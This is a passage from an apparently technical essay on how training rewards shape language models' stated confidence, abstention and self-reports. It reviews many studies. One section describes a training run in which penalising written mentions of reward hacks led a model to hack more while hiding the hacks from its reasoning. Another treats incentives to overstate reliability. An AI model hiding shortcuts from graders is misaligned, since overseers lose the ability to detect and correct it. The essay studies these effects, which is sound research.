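A penalty can also make a model stop answering altogether. *TruthRL* (2025), which used rewards of 1, 0 and −1, examined groups of responses that contained abstentions. Abstention increased over training in groups where every other response was wrong and decreased in groups where at least one was right. A good reward should do this, but the balance between the two kinds of group depends on how often the model answers correctly. *KARL* (2026) found that groups with only wrong answers and abstentions can dominate, and the model then collapses into abstaining. Any reward for abstaining that is higher than the reward for a wrong answer favours abstention in those groups.

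Collapse is hard to reverse because a group produces no update when every response in it abstains. In the puzzle run with a penalty of 10, abstention on the easier puzzles rose to 97% around step 80, then fell to 10% by step 300 as the model learned which puzzles it could solve. Presumably it was still answering often enough to be rewarded for some correct answers. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything.

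*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the weight of abstention for each question, using the group's other responses to estimate how well the model knows the answer. This method beat a fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets without losing accuracy. That is barely more than half, so the fixed reward is a reasonable choice when it doesn't collapse.

### Reports to a listener

So far the model has acted on its own reports. In the Delegate Game, for example, the model itself decided whether to delegate. Often a listener acts on the reports instead, which may be a second model, a program that routes questions to different models, or a user. The gradient has the same form, but the difference between *Q*(*c*) and *Q*(¬*c*) now depends on how the listener responds and on what the model and the listener are each rewarded for.

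Suppose a model has a 35% chance of being right, and when it says "I'm not sure", a router passes the question to a specialist that is right 60% of the time. If training rewards the model whenever the final answer is right, saying "I'm not sure" raises its expected reward from 0.35 to 0.60, and the update reinforces that report. If training rewards only the model's own right answers, saying "I'm not sure" lowers the expected reward to zero. If training rewards the model whenever a user accepts its answer, right or wrong, saying "I'm sure" earns the same reward whatever the model's chance *q* of being right, so the reward doesn't favor reports that depend on *q*.

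Mohamadi and colleagues built a router of the first kind from their puzzle models. It sent each question first to the model trained with a penalty of 10, and whenever a model abstained, it passed the question to one trained with a lower penalty. The router got 88.1% of the puzzles right with an average of 2.2 attempts, compared with about 84% for the unpenalised model alone. They trained each model separately, so no model was rewarded for helping the next one. The abstentions were useful to the router because the penalty had already made them informative.

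The economics paper *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses *cheap talk* between two parties whose interests differ only partly. Cheap talk means messages that cost nothing to send and that the listener can't verify. In the paper's best-known example, a speaker knows a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and a listener has to choose an action to match it. The speaker wants the action to be higher than the number by a fixed amount *b*.

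If the number is the model's chance of being right, *b* measures how much the model gains from seeming more reliable than it is. When *b* is zero, the speaker can report the exact number and the listener can believe it. When *b* is 0.1, exact reports break down because the speaker would always add a little and the listener would learn to discount it. The most informative stable arrangement then has only two messages, "below 30%" and "above 30%", which the listener treats as 15% and 65%. A modest conflict of interest therefore leaves reports informative but coarse. Once *b* reaches 0.25, no message carries any information.

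The result assumes that both sides have fully adapted to each other. A new user hasn't learned how much to discount a model's claims, so training that rewards acceptance could make the model more misleading than the theory predicts, at least for a while.

Informative reports may fail to develop even when the speaker and listener have identical interests. The speaker gains nothing by being informative if the listener ignores it, and the listener is right to ignore messages that are random. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) encountered this problem in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, where small networks with a shared reward had to invent their own signals. One task was a riddle in which prisoners can communicate only by leaving a light on or off. With four prisoners, networks that learned by ordinary reinforcement and shared no parameters did no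 better than networks that couldn't communicate. Learning was much faster when the researchers let the listener's gradients pass back through the message to the speaker, so that the speaker learned directly how its message should have changed.

A language model has an advantage over those networks because its listener already understands English. But a shared reward doesn't require the words to keep their English meaning. Two models that train together for long enough could come to use "fairly sure" to mean 30%, which would work between them but mislead anyone else.

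Training against a listener that resembles people avoids this problem. In *LACIE* (2024), Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal had one language model answer trivia questions and a second model, the listener, decide whether to accept each answer based on how confident it sounded. They then trained the first model to prefer responses that led the listener to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. When people took the listener's place, they accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model and about as many right ones as before. The trained model hedged more when it was likely to be wrong, and it abstained more often. It learned to sound as confident as it needed to for the listener to decide well, and in this case that made its reports more accurate even though it wasn't trained to state accurate probabilities.

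Experiments on people show that shared interests aren't quite enough. In *Optimally Interacting Minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) had pairs of people judge which of two brief displays contained a slightly different pattern. Each person decided alone, and if they disagreed, they talked it over and made a joint decision. Pairs with similar ability did better than their better member did alone, but pairs with very different abilities did worse.

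The researchers' explanation is that people communicate how strong their evidence feels relative to their own usual uncertainty. The pair's sensitivity is then the sum of the two individual sensitivities divided by √2, so talking helps only if the weaker member is at least 41% as sensitive as the stronger one. With sensitivities of 1 and 0.3, the pair's sensitivity is 0.92, so the stronger person would do better alone. Each person's confidence was informative, but the pair weighted both equally even though "very sure" was weaker evidence when it came from the weaker observer. Discrimination within each speaker therefore isn't enough for a listener who has to compare speakers. A router choosing among several models has the same problem and needs either calibrated reports or a record of how each model's past reports matched its accuracy.

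### When the grader reads the reasoning

A report can also affect the reward directly, even if it has no effect on the answer, when the grader scores the model's reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which this happened by accident. Google meant a penalty to discourage *reward hacks* themselves, but it also applied to the model's written reasoning. A reward hack is a shortcut that earns the score without doing the task as intended. For example, a model might write a program that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem.

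Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures from Google's safety document. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and openly mentioned ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. The 61% fall would then greatly overstate how much open hacking declined. Most of the fall would have come from the model using fewer of the telltale words when it mentioned a hack.

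The earlier gradient explains why a penalty like this can work so badly. Suppose a hack earns *g* more than an honest attempt, mentioning it incurs a penalty *m*, and carrying it out without writing down the plan lowers the expected reward by *w*. Relative to an honest attempt, a mentioned hack earns *g* − *m* and a hidden one earns *g* − *w*. If *m* is larger than *w*, training favours hiding the hack over mentioning it, and if *g* is also larger than *w*, the hidden hack earns more than an honest attempt. Only the usefulness of writing the plan down protects the report, and for an easy hack that usefulness may be very small. Dragan and Popa give the incident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

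The run was small and not part of any production model. Google also did a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. The penalty therefore probably caused the decline, and without it, the rewards trained the model neither to disclose its shortcuts nor to hide them.

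## Shared features and shared parameters

Outcome rewards directly train a model's reports only if those reports change what happens next. But the same network produces both the model's actions and its reports, so training the actions could also improve the reports. For example, a model might write that it is "about 40% sure this fixes the bug". Even if no reward depends on that sentence, the model may base it on the same internal signal it uses to decide whether to rerun the tests, and training may have made that signal more accurate.

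This reply to the argument combines two claims. The first is that a model's report draws on the same *feature* (a quantity computed in its activations) that guides its actions. The second is that an update which changes the model's actions also changes its reports, because both depend on the same *parameters*. Either claim can be true without the other. For example, an update may change how a model describes itself without making the description depend on any internal estimate.

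### What stated confidence predicts

If a model's report draws on the signal that guides its actions, the report should predict what the model will do. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated confidence predicts what a model will do better than it predicts whether the answer is right. Each model answered a question and then, in a separate step, rated its confidence, with no mention of abstaining. It later saw its answer again and chose either to commit, which would show the answer to an imaginary user, or to abstain and say "I don't know".

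Kumaran measured how well stated confidence ranked committed answers above abandoned ones, and how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating scale, the AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for commitment than for correctness. The gap was about as large in models that reason in writing before they answer. For models that don't, he repeated the comparison using the probability of the chosen option instead of stated confidence, and the two AUROCs differed by only 0.015 on average.

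The gap alone isn't evidence of two separate signals. If a model commits whenever its stated confidence is above 70%, stated confidence will predict its decisions perfectly, however poorly it predicts correctness. To test whether the signals are separate, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the answer's probability could account for. The remainder predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but was no better than chance at predicting correctness (0.49). When he instead removed the part of the answer's probability that stated confidence could account for, the remainder predicted both the decision (0.63) and correctness (0.69).

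He concludes that stated confidence reflects the model's readiness to commit to its answer, and isn't only a noisy estimate of being right. The test doesn't quite establish this, because it works only if errors in stated confidence don't carry over to the decision. Suppose a familiar name in the question makes the model overestimate its chance of being right. That would raise both its stated confidence and its willingness to commit without making the answer more accurate, which would produce the same results. Stated confidence and the decision do share something unrelated to correctness, but it could be either readiness to commit or a mistaken estimate.

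The earlier abstention experiments support the same conclusion. In all four models that Kumaran and colleagues tested, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after controlling for the answer's probability, although it predicted correctness less well than that probability did.

Kumaran also trained two probes on Gemma 4 31B's activations from just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining. One predicted whether the model would later abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94, and the other predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC of 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the AUROCs were only 0.68 and 0.53. The information about the decision therefore mostly appeared after the model had settled on an answer.

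Kumaran then used steering to test for causation. He took the difference in average activations between answers with high and low stated confidence, and removed the part of this direction that it shared with a similar direction for the answer's probability. Steering the model toward low confidence along the remaining direction made it abstain more often. Steering it toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it seldom abstained anyway. Something specific to stated confidence can therefore influence the decision to abstain. But he steered the model after it had rated its confidence, so the experiment doesn't show that a single change would affect both the rating and the decision. He didn't attempt this separation in Gemma 3 27B, where the two directions were too similar.

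### Directions for confidence and correctness

Kumaran's two probes used directions in Gemma 4 that were almost at right angles, or *orthogonal*. The directions' cosine similarity was −0.01, where 1 means identical and 0 means orthogonal.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found something similar before the model answers. They studied three pretrained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One prompt asked the model only to solve a problem, and another asked it only to rate its chance of solving it. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on activations from the end of the first prompt predicted how often the model got each problem right over 50 attempts, with a correlation of 0.80. A second probe predicted the stated confidence. The cosine between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Larger sets of directions were separated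 by nearly the same amount as sets chosen at random.

Orthogonal directions can still carry related information. Height and weight lie on perpendicular axes of a chart, but taller people usually weigh more. In Kumaran's experiments, models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones in every combination of model and question set, so abstention was related to correctness despite the near-zero cosine. Near-zero cosines also arise easily by chance. Two random directions in a 4,000-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude.

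The result also depends on how researchers choose the directions. When Miao and Ungar used differences between average activations instead of probe weights, the cosine between the confidence and accuracy directions in Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.26. A difference of averages includes everything that tends to accompany high confidence, while a probe's weights emphasise whatever helps most with prediction. So the evidence that the two signals are entirely separate is weaker than "orthogonal" suggests.

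With a joint prompt that asked for both a rating and a solution, the cosine between the averaged directions fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar attribute this to reasoning, which they say disrupts the model's assessment of its own ability. But the joint prompt in their appendix asks for the rating first, and they took the activations before the model had written anything. Reasoning that the model hadn't yet written can't have disrupted its rating, though being asked to solve the problem may have changed the activations.

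Their steering results are more convincing. Moving Llama-3.1-8B's activations along the stated-confidence direction shifted its average confidence on mathematics problems from 45% to as low as 18% or as high as 86%. They then used the accuracy probe to set the amount of steering for each problem, which lowered ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 in the same model. The activations therefore contained better information than the model's reports did. Directions from the pretrained models also shifted stated confidence in the instruction-tuned versions, so later training had kept this part of the mechanism.

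### A coupled report can be a poor guide

A model's stated confidence can perfectly predict whether it is ready to commit to an answer but only weakly predict whether the answer is correct. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and is ready to commit to 75% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. It states 90% confidence when it is ready to commit and 40% when it isn't. Its stated confidence then predicts its decisions with an AUROC of 1 but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.575. Its answers are correct 65% of the time when it states 90% and 48% of the time when it states 40%.

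*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) would presumably count this report as introspective. It proposes that a self-report is faithful if it shares computational structure with the decision it describes, regardless of what the report says. This criterion is a sensible test of whether a model has access to its own decision process, but it doesn't measure how often the model is right when it reports 90% confidence, which a programmer needs to know when deciding whether to run the tests again.

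Training on outcomes could improve such a report by making the model's readiness to commit depend more closely on whether it is right. The ordinary outcome reward never favours abstaining, so if anything it should make the model ready to commit to everything, and stated confidence would then be high everywhere. A penalty for wrong answers is more promising. The puzzle models that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with such penalties would provide a test. If stated confidence reflects readiness to commit, those models should have become better at stating their confidence, even though their training didn't reward this.

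Kumaran suggests that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning may have rewarded models for appropriate caution without tying that caution to correctness, but he points out that his experiments don't identify the cause. They compare finished models, so they can't show what any stage of training contributed.

### How an update to an action reaches a report

The claim about parameters has a simple mathematical form. Suppose the model takes action *a* after text *h* and receives an advantage *A*. The policy gradient moves the parameters by η*A*∇log π(*a* | *h*), where η is the learning rate. Now consider a report *c* that the model might write after some other text *h*′. For a small update, its log-probability changes by

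$$\Delta \log \pi(c \mid h') \approx \eta\,A\,\left\langle \nabla \log \pi(c \mid h'),\; \nabla \log \pi(a \mid h) \right\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. It is positive if the parameter changes that make the action more likely also tend to make the report more likely. Parameters that affect only the action or only the report contribute nothing.

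Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derive a formula of this kind for supervised training and preference tuning, and Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, derives one for reinforcement learning. Averaged over the actions the model might take, the formula becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta \log \pi(c \mid h')\right] \approx \eta\,\left\langle \nabla \log \pi(c \mid h'),\; \nabla J \right\rangle$$

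where *J* is the expected reward. This doesn't conflict with the proof that the expected gradient on a report written after the answer is zero. That proof covers the update from the report's own tokens, while this formula covers the update from the action's tokens, where the advantage depends on what the model chose.

The formula does not guarantee that the inner product is positive for accurate reports and negative for inaccurate ones. A very small network can show what determines its sign. The network has one internal signal, *x* = *sz*, where *z* is +1 if the tiling analysis is flawed and −1 if it is sound, and *s* is a parameter that sets the signal's strength. The model starts over with probability σ(*ux*) and reports "I'm not sure" with probability σ(*vx*), where σ(*y*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*y*)) converts any number into a probability. The action uses the parameter *u*, the report uses *v*,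 and both use *s*.

If starting over gets more reward after flawed analyses, finishing gets more after sound ones, and *u* is positive, training on the outcome reward increases *s*. Suppose *s* rises from 1 to 2 while *v* stays at 1. The model then reports "I'm not sure" after 88% of flawed analyses instead of 73%, and after 12% of sound ones instead of 27%. The report's AUROC rises from 0.73 to 0.88, even though no reward depended on the report. This is the best case for the idea that training the action also trains the report.

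But the result depends on *v*, which the action's reward doesn't train. If *v* is 0, the report stays random. If *v* is −1, the model reports doubt mainly about its sound analyses, and training makes this worse. Training can also increase *u* instead of *s*, which improves the actions without changing the reports. In this network, training shared parameters can strengthen an existing link between the signal and the report, but it can't create one.

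Sharing can do harm even when the link has the right sign. Suppose a model bases its stated confidence on the probability it gives its chosen answer. Outcome rewards can push that probability toward 100% even when the answer is right only 60% of the time, and stated confidence would rise with it. Stated confidence would still track the probability, but training would have made the probability a worse guide to whether the answer is right.

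### Updates that spread to the wrong places

Training a real network on one input also changes its outputs on inputs it treats as similar, and that similarity may have little to do with self-knowledge. Ren and Sutherland give the example of a network that recognises handwritten digits. Training it on an image of a 4 also makes it slightly more likely to label a 9 as a 4, because the two look alike.

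They also describe a *squeezing effect*, in which lowering the probability of an unlikely option mostly raises the probability of the most likely one. Suppose a model finishes its analysis with probability 85%, rechecks it with probability 10% and starts over with probability 5%. It starts over once and fails, so the update makes starting over less likely. After one large step of size 1 on the scores that determine these probabilities, finishing rises to 94%, starting over falls to 1%, and rechecking falls to 5%, although the model never tried rechecking. Doubtful reports may also become rarer if they share features with rechecking.

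The effect is strongest for responses that the model would rarely produce, such as those in preference tuning on text from other sources. GRPO trains on the model's own responses, so its batches contain fewer very unlikely choices, and over many batches the updates follow the average gradient. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, where the strength of the update varies from token to token.

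Tomihari identifies a cruder form of spreading. A language model turns the features of its last layer into token probabilities, and these features point in similar directions even for unrelated texts. Their average cosine was 0.61 in one model with about 3 billion parameters and 0.66 in another. When features are this similar, part of every update raises the probability of a rewarded token in *all* contexts. If "90" is the right answer to a geometry problem, reinforcing it could make the model slightly more likely to state 90% confidence in an answer about history. Over many problems with different answers, such effects should largely cancel. (Tomihari argues that this kind of spreading makes models more confident, but this refers to token probabilities, not stated confidence.)

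Researchers could also use the averaged formula to answer some of these questions without a full training run. They could save a set of answers with accurate and inaccurate reports, compute the gradient of the expected reward at a checkpoint, and check which reports a small step along that gradient would make more likely. The result would hold only for small updates from that checkpoint, but it would separate the effect of shared parameters from the effect of changes in the model's mistakes.

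### Models that describe their trained behaviour

The best-known evidence that training behaviour changes reports comes from *Tell me about yourself* (2025), by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned models on examples that showed particular behaviours without describing them, then asked the models about themselves. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), models trained to make risky choices between lotteries described themselves as "risk-seeking". Models trained to write code with security flaws sometimes said that their code was insecure. All of this training was supervised, so the models learned to imitate examples and received no reward. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes models' ability to report their learned behaviour as unreliable unless they are also trained to describe themselves.

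*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes the result to require privileged access to the model's internals. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, allow that the training that made the models risk-seeking may instead have also made them describe themselves that way. The formula would predict this if the two kinds of text had similar gradients. The behaviour and the description would then have a common cause, and changing the behaviour later might not change the description.

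Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for the smallest change that produces such descriptions. They repeated the experiments on risky choices and insecure code, and a third in which the model tries to get another player to say a secret word. They used supervised training with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. In its smallest form, the addition to a layer can move the activations along only one direction.

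With the smallest addition to the weights, in one layer, 100% of responses correctly described the trained behaviour for risky choices, 85% for insecure code, and 66% and 56% for two versions of the word game. A much larger addition across all layers gave 100%, 82%, 72% and 68%. Adding one fixed steering vector to the activations, without changing the weights, worked about as well as the smallest addition. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) had already found that fine-tuning on risky choices seemed to amount to learning a steering vector.

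This is direct evidence that one feature can change both what a model does and what it says about itself. But the feature need not represent anything about the model. One of the test questions was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", with a one-word answer. A vector that makes the model favour anything to do with risk would produce both risky choices and the answer "risk". Asking the model what a cautious stranger would prefer could distinguish this general preference from self-knowledge, because a model with self-knowledge should still answer "safety". The vectors were also specific to each behaviour. Those for risky choices and insecure code were nearly orthogonal, and each produced correct descriptions of the other behaviour only 10% to 22% of the time.

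### Reporting numerical preferences

Plunkett and colleagues made guessing much harder by asking the models for numbers. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chose between options of one kind. Macbeth, for instance, was shopping for a condo. The researchers randomly assigned each character weights from −100 to 100 for five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without ever mentioning the weights. The training was again supervised.

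The models learned to choose roughly as the characters would. The weights implied by their new choices had correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 with the characters' weights. In fresh conversations, with no choices to look back on, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The reported weights had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights implied by the models' choices. For the original models, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge of what people like in a condo can't explain the result. (Further training on accurate reports raised the correlations to about 0.75, but that is a different route.)

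A correlation of 0.54 means that the learned weights account for about 29% of the variation in the reported ones. This is substantial for an ability that nobody trained, but a user couldn't rely on any single reported weight. Because the experiment used characters, the models may have learned facts about Macbeth's taste rather than about their own processing. The researchers have since obtained similar results without the characters, which makes this less likely. They take no position on whether the models introspect, since fine-tuning could have stored a description of the weights while training the models to use them.

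These experiments concern a model's lasting tendencies rather than its stated confidence in a single attempt. A fixed vector adds the same thing to the activations for every question. It might make a model claim to be confident in general, but by itself it can't help the model tell a sound tiling analysis from a flawed one. The next section covers other work that provides evidence that models can report temporary states, such as a concept that researchers have inserted into their activations.

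### Reports that follow a change in behaviour

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, came closer to testing whether a report depends on the computation it describes. They asked models to predict a property of their own response to a prompt, such as the second letter of the word they would use to continue a sentence, without first writing the word. Models were poor at this at first, but supervised training on 30,000 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of prompts from 32.6% to 49.4%.

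The researchers then took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and changed its behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 responses from a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This stage was also supervised and included no questions about the model's own behaviour. On prompts where its responses had changed, the model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Its predictions had partly followed the change in behaviour without further training in self-prediction.

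In the small network above, this corresponds to training *v* first and then changing the shared part of the computation. Binder and colleagues propose a mechanism that would have this effect, in which the model computes its response internally and then extracts the property it needs. A report that uses the same computation as the action will change whenever that computation does. But the model had already been trained in self-prediction, so the experiment shows that training on behaviour can preserve an existing link between behaviour and report, not that it can create one.

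Self-prediction failed for properties of longer responses, such as the sentiment of a film review, which would be hard to work out internally in one step. In simpler cases, models predicted their own responses better than other models did. Llama 70B predicted its own responses with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on the same information about Llama, reached 31.8%. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that such an advantage could come from differences between the two models in training data or learning tendencies. GPT-4o and Llama each predicted its own responses better than the other model did, which rules out the simplest version of this objection, that one model is just better at prediction. Each model's own habits could still be easier for it to learn.

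Without special training, a model's self-descriptions seem to be much less specific to that model. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' reports agreed with one another and predicted other models' behaviour nearly as well as the reporting model's own. This suggests that the reports come from a general picture of how AI assistants behave. If so, updating a model's behaviour will have little effect on its reports unless it also changes that picture. The paper also found that training a model to predict its own behaviour changes that behaviour, so the model may end up describing how it used to behave.

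### An experiment with reinforcement learning

The formula applies to both supervised training and reinforcement learning, since supervised training works like reinforcement learning with an advantage of 1 on every example. Similar changes in behaviour could therefore produce similar changes in reports under either method. Agarwal (2026) compared the two methods directly in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* and found that both made reports worse.

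One experiment trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. In the supervised version, the model imitated recipes in which a program had replaced these ingredients. In the reinforcement learning version, the model was trained with GRPO, and its reward was the share of the five ingredients that its recipe left out. The model was not told about the ban in either version. The results below are averages over three runs of each method.

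| | Untrained | Supervised | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own ingredient lists that omit all five | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Traditional chef's lists that include at least one | 93% | 36% | 14% |
| Ingredients named as avoided, out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Both methods taught the model to avoid the ingredients, but when asked which ones it avoided, it named almost none. It also stopped mentioning them when asked what a traditional chef would use. Agarwal concludes that the model learned to suppress certain words everywhere, especially under GRPO, whose reward depended only on whether those words appeared. In the formula, the effect on self-reports has the wrong sign here, because naming garlic as an ingredient to avoid requires the word "garlic", which the training had made less likely in every context.

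The untrained model usually included at least one of the banned ingredients, so when it listed them as things it avoided, it was often wrong. The fall from 0.48 therefore doesn't mean that the model lost an accurate self-description. More importantly, the trained models followed a strict rule and still couldn't state it.

Agarwal argues that the failure is specific to listing the banned ingredients, because the model predicted its recipes with 87.8% accuracy per ingredient when asked directly what it would use. But only 19% of the recipes behind that figure left out garlic, whereas the successfully trained models left out all five ingredients more than 90% of the time. The figure seems to come from a model that hadn't learned the ban, so it isn't evidence that the trained models could describe their behaviour when asked directly.

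A second GRPO reward was meant to teach the model to avoid the ingredients in answers about what it would use and include them in answers about what a chef would use. Whenever one behaviour improved, the other got worse, and the model ended up including the ingredients in almost all its answers. A larger model or longer training might have solved this, but in this case the shared parameters made the distinction harder to learn.

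Stated confidence doesn't usually have this problem, because an ordinary outcome reward doesn't penalise expressions of doubt. The design used by Plunkett and colleagues would give a fairer comparison. A program could reward a model for choosing the condo that scores higher under a hidden set of weights, and researchers could then ask the model for the weights. The rewarded choices and the reported numbers would have few words in common, so suppressed vocabulary would be a less likely explanation if the model failed to report the weights.

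## What pretraining already taught about putting states into words

In the small network described above, training on actions improved the report only if the parameter linking the internal signal to the report already had the right sign. A real language model has processed a great deal of text before reinforcement learning begins, and pretraining may already have set that parameter. If the model's words of doubt depend on its own uncertainty from the start, outcome rewards don't have to teach it to report anything. They can sharpen the estimate, and the report will improve too, as long as training doesn't break the link. (A penalty for departing from the starting model would help to protect it.)

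### Hedging as training data

People hedge more about obscure facts. A history book gives the date of a famous treaty without comment, but it may say that diplomats "probably" signed a forgotten one in 1847. To predict the word "probably", a model needs an internal quantity that is high for forgotten treaties and low for famous ones. The model's own uncertainty would work, because a forgotten treaty also appears rarely in the training text, which leaves the model's probabilities spread over many possible dates. If "probably" comes to depend on that spread, the model will hedge whenever it is uncertain, even on topics that no human writer hedged about.

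The network could instead learn which topics *people* find obscure and predict "probably" from that. One reader of the sceptical essay on introspection objects that pretraining on human self-description is training in acting, because it teaches a model what a person would say. Where the model works differently from people, an accurate description of itself would predict human text badly, so pretraining would push the model to hide the difference.

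Zakharova makes a philosophical version of this objection in *Missing the Subject*. She argues that models base their self-reports on public text, which could equally support a judgement about some other system. On the view she adopts, people who introspect can't be wrong about whose doubt they are noticing. A model that infers doubt because a question is about an obscure treaty could be wrong about this, since the same inference would apply to anyone who read the question.

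Imitation could still produce quite informative reports. Suppose half the questions are obscure to people, and a model answers 40% of those and 90% of the familiar ones correctly. It states 60% confidence on every obscure question and 90% on every familiar one, copying how a person would express confidence. The AUROC of its stated confidence is about 0.77, higher than the averages of 0.69 to 0.74 that Del and colleagues measured in real reasoning models, even though its reports don't depend on its own uncertainty.

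### Where human and model difficulty differ

The two views make different predictions about questions that are hard for people but easy for the model, or the reverse. Language models have often miscounted the letters in words a child could spell, yet they can recall the publication years of minor novels, which few people know. If a model's words of doubt depend on its own uncertainty, it should sound unsure about the letters and sure about the novel, whereas if it is acting, it should do the opposite. A researcher could collect questions on which human and model success rates are nearly unrelated, ask the model for its confidence in each answer, and see which success rate the stated confidence follows.

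*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with activations instead of words. It used about 4,000 problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition, each with a difficulty score derived from secondary-school students' results. Probes on activations from the end of the prompt predicted the human score with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the model's own success rate with correlations of only 0.40 to 0.64. Simple word statistics predicted human difficulty almost as well as the probes, at 0.72 to 0.74.

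The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers estimated GPT-OSS-20B's success rates from only five attempts per problem. No probe could predict such noisy figures as well as it could predict a score based on many students. But the researchers used 50 attempts for the two Qwen models, and probes still predicted the student-based score better, at 0.85 and 0.87 against 0.64 for the models' success rates.

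The activations did contain information about the model's own difficulties, and it predicted GPT-OSS's failures better than the human scores did. But the model's reasoning was longer on problems that people find harder, even among problems it solved reliably. The acting view predicts roughly this pattern for stated confidence. However, problems that people find hard may also need more steps, and the longer reasoning may be why the model solved them reliably.

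Reinforcement learning may strengthen a model's representation of difficulty as humans judge it. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model during GRPO training. Their probe for human-judged difficulty improved as test accuracy rose, while a probe for difficulty estimated from language models' performance got worse. Some of that decline is expected, because estimates based on past performance go out of date as a model improves.

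A signal that people's text can't supply would have to be specific to the model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own activations or another model's. Across all questions, the two kinds of probe mostly performed alike, because any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. Where the models disagreed, probes trained on the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics.

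This method exaggerates the advantage. A probe on another model's activations learns to rely on that model's chance of success, which is misleading where the two models disagree. But there would be no advantage without some private information. On factual questions, then, a model's words of doubt could reflect information that an actor couldn't get from the question. In mathematics, the researchers probed only the question, before the model had started to solve it, so private information could still appear later.

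Studies give mixed results on whether models describe themselves better than other models can. In *Strangers to Themselves*, models given a record of their own past behaviour predicted their behaviour with an average correlation of 0.19, while an outside model given the same record reached 0.28. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that models had no consistent advantage in predicting whether their own answers were right. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its decisions helped to predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models did, even stronger ones. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that models predicted their own responses better, on average, than other models did.

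These results needn't conflict. A model can predict what it will write by partly computing it, but computing an answer doesn't show whether the answer is right. A model's advantage in predicting its own behaviour may therefore not extend to estimating how likely its answers are to be right.

There is also some evidence from training data that models imitate expressions of confidence instead of reporting an internal estimate. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) traced stated confidence to the training examples that most influenced it. For some models, especially OLMo2-13B, these examples often mentioned confidence but had nothing to do with the question.

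### Calibration in base models and after later training

Pretraining produces one kind of calibrated estimate. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Nearly all the *base models* (models with pretraining only) were well calibrated when they answered directly, whatever their size.

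Their explanation is that miscalibration would leave an easy improvement unmade. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 70% on some recognisable set of questions but is right only 60% of the time. With two possible answers, its average prediction loss is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696$$

Lowering the 70% to 60% reduces the loss to 0.673. Pretraining should produce a change this simple if the model can predict the distribution of its answers before it writes one. An outcome reward has the opposite effect because it favours giving the likelier answer a probability of 1.

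Nakkiran and colleagues tested this condition by training small additions to base models to predict the distribution of the models' own answers. The models that were easy to train this way were also better calibrated. Base models lost their calibration in mathematics when they reasoned before answering. The theory predicts this, because a model usually can't tell at the start what answer its reasoning will reach.

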